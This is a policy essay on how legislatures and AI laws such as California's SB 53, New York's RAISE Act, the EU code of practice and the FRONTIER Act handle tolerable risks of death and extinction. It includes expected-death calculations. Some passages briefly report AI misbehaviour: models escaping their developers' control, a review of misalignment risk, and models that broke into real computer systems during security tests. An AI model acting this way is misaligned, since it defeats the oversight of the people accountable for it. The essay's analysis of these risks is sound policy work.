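A package might still help if it combined several hazards. Suppose a commission proposed to relax a chemical limit, causing 40 more deaths a year, and to spend the savings on road barriers that prevent 200. A member could defend a vote for the package as saving 160 lives, while a separate vote on the chemical would look like a vote for 40 deaths. No base-closure commission has set a tolerated level of deaths.

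The **REINS Act**, a US proposal, would stop any major agency rule from taking effect until both houses of Congress approved it and the president signed it. Major rules include those with a yearly effect on the economy of at least $100 million. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, had raised a similar idea for agency rules in general, and Schoenbrod helped draft a 1999 bill against delegation. The House passed versions of the REINS Act five times between 2011 and 2023, but the Senate passed none of them.

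Agencies usually count prevented deaths as an economic effect, so at $9 million per statistical life a rule could be major because it prevented about 11 deaths a year:

$100,000,000 ÷ $9,000,000 ≈ 11

The REINS Act would make members of Congress vote on many rules about deadly risks. But if an agency left a hazard alone, there would be no rule to vote on, and the product could go on killing 340 people a year without a roll call. If the agency did issue a limit, either house could block it by doing nothing. The act would therefore expose supporters of new protections more than members who prefer the existing risk.

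A weaker law, the Congressional Review Act of 1996, already gives Congress a fast way to overturn new rules. In its first eighteen months, agencies issued thousands of rules, but the Senate voted on only one and the House on none. Schoenbrod took this as proof that legislators avoid responsibility. Schuck disagreed, arguing that agencies often change a rule to satisfy a committee before a vote is needed. Since then, Congress has overturned more than 30 rules, starting in 2001 with an OSHA rule on workplace strain injuries, and nearly all of the votes came soon after the presidency changed parties. Members evidently will vote on rules when they can claim credit for undoing the other party's work.

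Since 2010, a stricter law in Florida has required the legislature to ratify any rule that would cost more than $1 million over five years. In 2017, a dozen residents of a nursing home died after Hurricane Irma knocked out its air conditioning. The next spring, the legislature ratified rules requiring backup power. So compulsory approval doesn't always block safety rules, but these legislators were responding to deaths that had already happened.

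A legislature can ask experts to recommend a number and then vote on it. Britain's Climate Change Committee recommends a cap on greenhouse-gas emissions for each five-year period, and Parliament must approve the cap that ministers propose. Parliament approved six of these caps between 2009 and 2021, broadly as the committee had advised. This worked while the main parties agreed on the goal, but in 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the law that set up this process.

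Legislators don't have to accept the experts' number. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended an annual average of no more than 5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. The European Parliament at first voted to require this by 2035, then accepted a limit of 10 by 2030 in a compromise with national governments. Members openly chose a looser limit than experts had recommended, though they were voting on a concentration of particles rather than a number of deaths. The Dutch flood standards come closest to a case of legislators approving a tolerated risk of death, because experts derived the standards from such a risk.

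Legislators can blame experts, but experts can't say how much safety is worth. A proposal would be more honest if it listed several limits, with the expected deaths and costs of each, and let the legislature choose. Legislators would also have less protection, because they could no longer say they had simply followed the science.

A **citizens' assembly** brings together ordinary people, picked by lot to resemble the population, to hear evidence and make recommendations. Members don't face re-election, so they can say things that politicians won't. In 2017 an Irish assembly recommended much more liberal abortion laws than most politicians had been willing to propose, and the next year about two-thirds of voters supported repealing the constitutional ban. This is encouraging because abortion involves sacred values at least as strongly as chemical limits do.

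Governments can still ignore an assembly. In 2020 a French convention on climate change proposed lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour, mainly to reduce emissions, and President Macron set the idea aside.

No national assembly appears to have chosen a tolerated level of deaths. The nearest equivalent may be the Citizens Council that advised NICE in England. In 2006 most of the council's members thought the health service should sometimes spend more than usual to rescue an identifiable person in immediate danger. NICE declined to adopt this as a general rule because other, unidentified patients would lose treatment. Careful deliberation evidently didn't remove the preference for identified lives, so an assembly might set a stricter limit for a hazard with visible victims than for one that kills more people unnoticed.

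People who accept open rationing may still distrust whoever does it. In *Rationing cancer treatment*, an interview study from Norway, participants all endorsed explicit criteria for setting priorities, but they distrusted the central process that applied them. An assembly or legislature that published a tolerated number of deaths would probably meet the same distrust, and would need to show how it had reached that number.

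## What do AI laws and bills say about acceptable catastrophe?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on catastrophic AI risk, the chance that an advanced AI system causes or enables mass death or comparable harm. Illinois's legislature passed a bill on it in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), and members of the US Congress have proposed several more. The California and New York laws each use a number of deaths to determine which risks a company must manage and report, but the company decides how much of that risk is acceptable.

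### Fifty deaths in California

California's SB 53, from September 2025, applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human supervision.

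SB 53 doesn't prohibit a company from creating such a risk. It requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework that describes how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it weighs both before releasing the model. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a company with a lax standard complies with SB 53 if it describes the standard honestly and follows it.

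### Why "50 deaths" is no vote to accept 49

The 50 in SB 53 is a severity threshold. Suppose one AI model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people. Another contributes every year to 40 separate accidents that each kill one person. Their expected tolls are:

10,000 × (1/1,000) = 10 deaths a year

40 × 1 = 40 deaths a year

Only the first model poses a catastrophic risk under SB 53, although the second is expected to cause 40 deaths, four times as many. California hasn't approved those deaths, because SB 53 leaves every other law in force and the second company could still face lawsuits or prosecution. SB 53 also requires a developer to tell the state if losing control of a frontier model causes even one death.

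The definition also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities. A military AI system that endangered thousands of people could therefore fall outside the definition, but that would not mean California had consented to their deaths.

SB 53 doesn't forbid 51 deaths either. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to likelihood only in the words "foreseeable" and "material", and the law doesn't define either word. A yearly chance of one in 100 might be material, and so might a chance of one in 10,000.

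An opponent could misread the number in another way. SB 53 treats 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage as alternative triggers, and dividing one by the other gives:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 50 = $20 million

An advertisement could divide the law's $1 billion figure by its 50 people and unfairly accuse legislators of pricing a life at $20 million. The 50 includes people who are seriously injured, and nobody has to pay $20 million for anything. Still, legislators voted for the law with both figures in the same sentence.

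### New York's deleted limit

New York's legislature first voted for something closer to a risk tolerance. The bill it passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred a large developer from releasing a model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill set no probability at which a risk became unreasonable, but the word implies that some risks are too large whatever the company thinks of them. The Attorney General could have asked a court to block a release, or to impose a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

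Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, known as the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The law firm Davis Polk reports that she made her approval conditional on amendments that brought the bill closer to California's law. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) drops the ban on unreasonable risk, adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, and lowers the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

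New York therefore halved its death threshold, from 100 to 50, while removing its only limit on the risk itself. In California, an earlier draft of SB 53 referred to more than 100 people, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators lowered that figure to 50 while weakening other parts of the bill. The lower counts only extend the laws to smaller disasters and don't show that either state had become less willing to accept deaths.

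Neither version of the RAISE Act lets victims sue under it. Both preserve a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm.

### Europe's acceptance criteria

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. It defines these risks as including large-scale harm to public health and safety, without giving a number of deaths or a probability. A separate code of practice explains how companies can comply. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts.

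Companies that sign the code commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria", according to the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, and to using those criteria to decide whether to develop, sell or use a model. The code is more direct than the American state laws because it requires companies to write down what is acceptable. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that each company chooses its own acceptable level of risk. The criteria must be measurable and based on what the model can do. They must also be set before the company decides on a release, so it can't easily relax its standard if a finished model is more dangerous than expected.

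The decision about how much risk is acceptable is two steps removed from elected politicians. The European Parliament and national governments adopted the Act, experts drafted the code, and companies supply the criteria. If a model met its developer's criteria and then caused a disaster, politicians could blame the experts for the code or the company for its criteria.

### Benefits that outweigh catastrophe

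A bill in the US Congress goes further and defines what is acceptable. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's threshold of more than 50 people and defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

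The phrase attaches the word "acceptable" to the mitigation and not to the risk, which makes it sound milder than it is. Suppose that a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and, even with all its safeguards, has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing five million people. At $9 million per statistical life, the expected loss is:

5,000,000 × (1/1,000) × $9,000,000 = $45 billion a year

The benefits are larger, so the safeguards are acceptable on this calculation. The bill didn't require anyone to calculate this way, and an assessor could give extra weight to disasters that kill many people at once, as HSE does. But the definition set no limit on the risk as long as the benefits were greater. It also had no equivalent of HSE's rule that even a tolerable risk must be as low as reasonably practicable.

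Weighing a product's benefits against mass death is close to what Tetlock and colleagues call a taboo tradeoff, yet members of both parties sponsored language that does this. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan shows that the phrase was already in the sponsors' draft the previous month. Their sponsorship is slight evidence against the theory that politicians can't openly make such comparisons, although a definition on the second page of a bill attracts much less attention than a number of deaths in a speech.

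The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license private "independent verification organizations", which would assess the largest developers, so Congress would not apply the test itself. The sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking power "narrow". Each verifier would propose its own methods for judging whether safeguards were acceptable, and the Under Secretary would have to find those methods adequate. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved failed the test. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), it would also have broad immunity from lawsuits, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct.

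### The proposals in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Trahan's is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

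A regulator that can block dangerous models has to decide how much danger is too much, even if its statute sets no numerical limit. It would make that decision one model at a time, much as the FDA does with drugs. If a model it approved killed people, members of Congress could blame the regulator.

Under the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, a court would judge the developer after the harm. The threat of liability should make companies more careful about accidents they could pay for. But at $9 million each, five million deaths would cost $45 trillion, which no company could pay, so the threat deters the largest disasters less than their size would justify.

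In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, a set of voluntary commitments that Congress never voted on. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

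The texts that define a catastrophe or an acceptable risk compare as follows:

| Text | Number of deaths or serious injuries | What the number does | Tolerated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 | Defines coverage | None |
| RAISE Act, first version | 100 or more | Defines the harm in a ban on "unreasonable" risk | None |
| RAISE Act, amended | More than 50 | Defines coverage | None |
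| EU AI Act and code | None | Not applicable | None; companies write their own criteria |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 50 | Defines coverage | None; benefits must outweigh the risk |

The laws and proposals differ more in who makes the judgement and who answers for it:

| Text | Who decides what is acceptable | Who answers if the judgement is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | The developer | Nobody under these laws, unless the developer also broke its own framework or a reporting rule |
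| EU AI Act and code | The developer | The developer, which the Commission can fine for breaking the Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed private verifiers | The verifier, which can lose its licence but is mostly immune from lawsuits |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator that approves models | The regulator, at least politically |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The regulator, and courts after any harm | The developer, through liability |
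| White House accord | Companies and auditors, under standards not yet due | Nobody by law, because the commitments are voluntary |

### What the developers decided

The laws in force leave developers to judge how much risk is acceptable, so the developers' own safety frameworks ought to state the risk they will tolerate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. On setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored highest at 22%, OpenAI scored 16%, xAI scored 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%.

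None of the twelve frameworks combined a severity with a probability. xAI set its threshold for cyberterrorism and weapons of mass destruction at over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't specify how likely such harm could be before the company would stop. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It explained that its thresholds for that risk were only exploratory. When legislatures left companies to decide how much risk to tolerate, the companies mostly wrote severity thresholds or general language.

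Some frameworks also judge risk by comparison with competitors. Anthropic's said that the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival had developed equally dangerous capabilities without them, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. Suppose that the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, and that ten companies in turn follow this reasoning and each raise it by a tenth. The chance becomes:

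(1/1,000) × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 390

Every company could truthfully call its own contribution small, although together they would have more than doubled the risk.

The scores have limits because Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers and had to use judgement to score vague sentences. They also scored only what companies had written, so a developer with careful private procedures could score badly. Readers can check the absence of a stated probability more easily than the percentages, because they can look for one in the companies' documents.

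California's penalties may discourage developers from filling this gap, because the Attorney General could more easily test a promise to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in 100,000 than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

### When a developer calls the risk "low"

Anthropic stated in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But METR called the report "far from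 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

"Low" could also describe very different levels of risk. For a disaster that kills a million people, a yearly chance of one in 100 means 10,000 expected deaths a year, while one in a million means one. METR assessed the size of the risk, which doesn't settle whether anyone should accept it. If the risk is low mainly because the models are weak, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too.

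### Who should set the figure?

Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that regulators are ultimately the most appropriate bodies to define risk thresholds for AI, but wanted companies to start the work. In *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), Levy and Perl reviewed the EU AI Act, China's rules, the main US federal guidance and an international treaty. They found that no major framework for regulating AI defined an acceptable level of risk in measurable terms.

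Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first announce the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which a system must work. Engineers would then test the system and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The system would pass only if this bound was no higher than the announced probability. Levy and Perl insist that developers can't choose the probability, because it is a moral judgement that testing can't supply. They compare choosing it to setting a speed limit.

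Their example is an automatic braking system for cars, with an acceptable failure probability of one in a billion per hour of operation. Simply running the system would be a slow way to prove that it met this standard. To be 99% confident, testers would need about this many hours without a failure:

ln(100) × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 4.6 billion hours

Levy and Perl avoid most of this by measuring how close the system comes to making a mistake and estimating the failure rate from that. The estimate is only guaranteed if the measurements follow a bell curve, and Levy and Perl report that measurements from language models often don't. The method covers random errors, not deliberate attacks, so it would be of little use for estimating the chance that a terrorist uses a model to design a weapon, one of the main dangers SB 53 covers.

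A legislature could still announce a risk tolerance before anyone can test precisely whether companies meet it, and require companies to make the best case they can that they do. Levy and Perl say only that the public authority must choose its figure through a process it can defend to the people affected. Developers mostly haven't involved the public either. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they sought guidance from regulators or the public on a risk tolerance, and almost every company scored zero.

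### Signs of motive

Legislators would probably write vague AI laws if they feared blame, but also if they had no reliable estimates. California's records give some evidence about which explanation fits. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes his explanation that any such law should be "based on empirical evidence and science". He worried about holding back innovation, but he also wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before it acted.

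SB 53 was the narrower successor to that bill, and legislators narrowed it further to "address opposition concerns", in the committee's words. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and let companies withhold risk assessments of their internal models from the public. Two industry groups still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. As with the Clean Air Act in 1990, these changes fit coalition bargaining better than blame avoidance.

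In 1990, however, senators had a numeric limit to bargain over. The committee's list of changes to SB 53 includes no tolerated probability, and SB 1047 used the word "unreasonable". Perhaps nobody proposed a number because nobody thought one was possible, or because everyone expected it to be unpopular. Either reason would leave little trace in the record. The California Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, so members evidently weren't afraid of a death count that only defined what the bill covered.

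The uncertainty was real. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a "lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field, which it attributes to rapid technological change. The committee told California's legislators that experts disagreed considerably about the danger of deceptive AI systems. Congress had a forecast of deaths when it repealed the national speed limit, but no comparable forecast existed for AI.

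But uncertainty better explains why the laws give no estimate of the risk than why they set no limit on how much is acceptable. Legislators could set a limit, such as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing 1,000 lives, without knowing whether any model met it. They could also ask someone to study the question, as Congress did in 1990. California told its Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new AI office can recommend any change to the law, so it could propose a limit later.

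One part of SB 53 could even increase the blame on the state after a disaster. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. If one of those models caused a disaster, reporters would ask what the state had known. Until then, the public is unlikely to see these summaries, because the law exempts them from public-records requests.

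## Does catastrophic AI risk make avoidance likelier or harder to sustain?

Catastrophic AI risk probably makes legislators more likely to avoid stating a tolerable risk of human extinction, but it could make it harder for them to avoid setting a tolerable risk for smaller disasters. A member of Congress who names a tolerable chance of extinction could lose votes immediately, and no voters would be left after an extinction to punish a member who had avoided the question. After an AI disaster that killed thousands, survivors could ask what Congress had known and why it hadn't acted.

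### Blame that may never come

Suppose that voting for a numeric limit on AI risk costs a member one unit of support now. If he avoids the vote and a disaster happens, voters will blame him for inaction. When the chance of a disaster during his term is 1%, avoiding the vote is the worse choice only if:

0.01 × later blame > 1, so later blame > 100

With a 1% chance of disaster, a member has reason to name an acceptable number of deaths only if the later blame would hurt him more than 100 times as much as naming the number now. Elections can seldom produce such a difference, because the worst voters can do is remove him from office. Even if a disaster would make his defeat certain, a 1% chance of one adds at most one percentage point to his chance of losing. A member who cared only about re-election would therefore refuse to name a number if doing so made defeat two percentage points more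 likely.

This calculation assumes that voting for a limit would protect him completely after a disaster. If it only halved the blame, the later blame would have to hurt him 200 times as much as the vote does now. But a member who expects to serve five terms has a 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵) chance of facing a disaster, which lowers the original ratio from 100 to about 20.

Some experts think the danger is much greater than 1% a term. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, more than 270 experts judged the harm AI might do between 2025 and 2030. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5%, according to the news site PPC Land. Spread over three two-year House terms, that is about 8% a term. At that rate, the later blame would have to be only about 13 times as great as the political damage of voting now to outweigh it.

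A higher chance of extinction doesn't have this effect. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to make AI pursue its developers' intentions, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was more than 10%. That is about 2% for each House term. But extinction would leave no voters to blame legislators, so the expected blame is zero at 2% or any other probability.

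Members and their families would die too, and most members presumably care about that more than about any election. This gives them a reason to reduce the risk, which they can do by supporting a strict regulator, but much less reason to state publicly how much risk should remain.

### Experts who disagree

Expert disagreement gives legislators a respectable reason to wait. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from effectively zero to 99%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which means a minority gave very high figures.

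No AI system has yet caused mass death, so experts have no accident record to check their estimates against. Suppose Congress limited the chance of extinction to 1%. An expert who believed the chance was 0.01% would call the law pointless, while one who believed it was 50% would say no advanced model could comply. A member of Congress could cite either expert as a reason to vote no.

Disagreement among experts also protects members after a disaster. If an AI disaster killed thousands, a member who had opposed a limit could point to the experts who had thought it almost impossible. This excuse weakens as accidents accumulate or as experts come to agree.

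### The arithmetic of a vote

About 8.2 billion people are alive. If a law tolerated a one-in-a-million chance each year that AI would kill all of them, the expected toll would be:

8,200,000,000 × (1/1,000,000) = 8,200 deaths a year

About 340 of the expected deaths would be American, the same number as for the dangerous product in the earlier examples. The product would kill roughly 340 Americans every year, though. The AI system would almost certainly kill nobody in any given year, or in a whole century. Higher limits give these results:

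| Tolerated chance of extinction each year | Expected deaths a year | Expected American deaths a year | Chance of extinction within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,200 | 340 | 0.01% |
| One in 10,000 | 820,000 | 34,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 82 million | 3.4 million | 63% |

A legislator would find even the lowest limit hard to defend in public. An opponent could advertise it as "8,200 deaths a year", which is misleading because the risk would kill no one in nearly every year. "A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone" is more accurate but perhaps harder to defend, because voters may ask why anyone should gamble with their children at all. They could also ask how the legislator knew the chance was one in a million and not one in a thousand, and nobody could give a convincing answer.

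Most people would find a 1% annual risk of human extinction indefensible on the numbers alone. The expected deaths each year would be about as many as in the Second World War, and humanity would be more likely than not to die out within a century.

In an interview published in 1959, Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, that chance would equal 24,600 expected deaths at today's population. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no sign that readers objected. The physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made the figure up. Compton was also speaking long after the tests had ended safely and the war had been won, so a politician asking permission for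 a new risk could expect less tolerance.

Physicists were more cautious after a later controversy. Around 2000, some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. One team of physicists cited the Moon's survival as evidence that the chance was very small. Under two of their three sets of assumptions, they could rule out only a chance above roughly one in 10,000 or one in 50,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error".

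Kent pointed out that such limits aren't reassuring when the accident would kill six billion people. Even another team's much lower limit, two in 100 million, allowed up to 120 expected deaths. The first team withdrew its reassurance and wrote, "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit". Both teams had calculated the highest risk consistent with the evidence, and they had theoretical reasons to think the real risk was far lower. But the first team's withdrawal shows that experts who don't face elections may also decline to name a tolerable chance of extinction.

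Kent thought people should agree on acceptable risk limits before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment. He used the rules for radiation as a comparison and calculated that the yearly chance of a global catastrophe should be no higher than about one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵).

A recent proposal for AI is far less strict. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, includes a cap on the existential risk that each leading company may create, for example 1% a month. One company operating at that cap for a year would create a risk of:

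1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

That is about 100 trillion times Kent's limit. The cap might still make people much safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that must obey a similar cap without falling more than a year behind schedule. It starts from a 75% chance, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, that unrestricted development would end in a permanent loss of human control. If safety research is productive enough, one policy that respects both limits lowers this chance to 8% in the model. It also reduces the value customers would get from AI services over five years by 13%.

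If the loss of control killed everyone, the policy would reduce expected deaths by about 5.5 billion, from 6.2 billion to about 660 million. An opponent could still accuse a member who voted for it of approving a 1% chance of doomsday every month. The Dutch parliament could present its flood standards as better protection because residents already knew that dikes sometimes fail. Members of Congress would first have to persuade voters that the existing danger was much greater than 1% a month.

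### A disaster with survivors

Numbers for smaller disasters are easier to defend. Suppose that a law tolerates a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 5,000 people. The expected toll is:

5,000 × (1/10,000) = 0.5 deaths a year

Governments already set limits on risks of this kind. Koessler and colleagues mention that Britain's nuclear regulator applies to each plant the same two yearly limits that HSE applies to the public's risk of death. A legislator could argue that AI companies should meet a similar standard.

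A strict limit might even protect members after a disaster. Imagine that nine out of ten advanced models exactly meet the one-in-10,000 limit, while the tenth secretly has a one-in-100 chance of causing such an attack. If one of the ten then causes an attack, the chance that it was the model that broke the limit is:

(0.1 × 0.01) ÷ ((0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.0001)) ≈ 92%

After a disaster, members who had voted for a strict numerical limit on risk could plausibly blame the company for breaking the law, or the regulator for failing to notice. If the law had only banned "unreasonable" risk, the company could argue that its risk had been reasonable and the disaster was bad luck. Members who had voted for a lax limit could not shift the blame to a breach of the law, because the disaster would be consistent with the risk they had approved. For disasters that leave survivors, members who want to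 avoid blame could therefore prefer a strict number to a vague word.

This depends on someone being able to measure the risk, at least roughly, and on legislators thinking that far ahead. It also fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to hold a hearing. The state AI laws put a disaster that kills 60 people in the same category as one that kills everyone, which makes it harder for legislators to treat the two differently.

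The two kinds of disaster also differ in what people can learn from them. After an attack that killed thousands, investigators could work out how the model had contributed, and Congress could tighten the limit. Legislators often act after people have died, as Florida's did on backup power for nursing homes. When they wait this long to address a hazard like a power failure, people die, but society survives to correct the mistake. Waiting can't work for extinction unless smaller accidents give enough warning.

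### A danger that developers discuss in public

AI developers have announced the danger of their technology themselves, whereas officials knew about the danger of asbestos for decades before the public did. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger's estimate came the next day. Within a week the head of Anthropic had called for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had agreed.

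These warnings make ignorance a poor excuse. If an AI disaster kills thousands in 2028, opponents could quote what the companies said in 2026 and ask what each member did about it. The warnings therefore increase the later blame a member would face in the calculation above, but not the chance that a disaster happens before the member retires.

The developers have also declined to make the decision for Congress. OpenAI says in its blueprint for a federal framework that no single company should decide the pace of AI, and that the choice should be made democratically. OpenAI says this partly to avoid blame. But when legislators leave a decision to companies and the companies publicly return it, people can more easily see that nobody has made it.

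Accidents could have a similar effect. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Google and Meta confirmed incidents of their own. According to Reuters, the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps as early as December. The incidents killed nobody, and regulators have so far asked how companies contain their models. Regulators can ask that without saying how much risk is tolerable.

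Because everyone bears the risk of extinction, a limit on it wouldn't single out the old or the residents of one town, so it should avoid the anger that followed the EPA's "senior death discount". But people who share a danger with the whole world may feel little need to organise against it. SmarterArticles reports that about 300 people joined what was then the largest protest specifically on AI safety, in London in February 2026. About 96% of the people at risk live outside the United States and can't vote for Congress.

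### Growth against extinction

Economists have written down the tradeoff that legislators avoid. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that makes people richer but might kill them all. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Using the AI for another year therefore costs each person:

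1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption

The gain is 10%, so society should continue. As people get richer, they value each year of life more relative to their consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

When that happens depends on how much people benefit from extra wealth. Economists often assume "log utility", which means that doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare whether they are poor or rich. Under this assumption, the value of a year of life rises from six to ten times consumption only when people are e⁴, or about 55, times richer. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is:

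1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33%

In the model, the best choice is therefore to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a two-in-three chance of becoming 55 times richer. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the first year brings a 12% loss for a 10% gain, so society should never start.

The result also changes if extra wealth loses its value faster. Jones measures how quickly it does so with a number, γ, which is 1 for log utility. When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would add only a limited amount to a person's welfare. Society should then stop after about four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

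A second model asks what one-time risk of extinction society should accept for permanently faster growth, and whether the answer changes if AI also halves the death rate from other causes, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100:

| How fast extra wealth loses its value | Highest acceptable risk, wealth only | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% |
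| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives have such a large effect because each added year is worth as much as the years before it, while another car or holiday is worth less to someone who is already rich.

These aren't estimates of how much risk governments should accept. Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". The models leave out the option of waiting while safety research makes AI less dangerous. They also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, because humanity could recover from losing 10% of its population but not from extinction, and they would therefore want a stricter limit.

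The most awkward result for a legislature is how much the acceptable risk depends on γ. Two members could agree on every fact about AI and still differ on whether to accept a 2% or a 35% chance of extinction, because they disagree about how much people benefit from extra wealth as they get richer, which scientists can't settle for them.

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), Jones asks an easier political question. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth:

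1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

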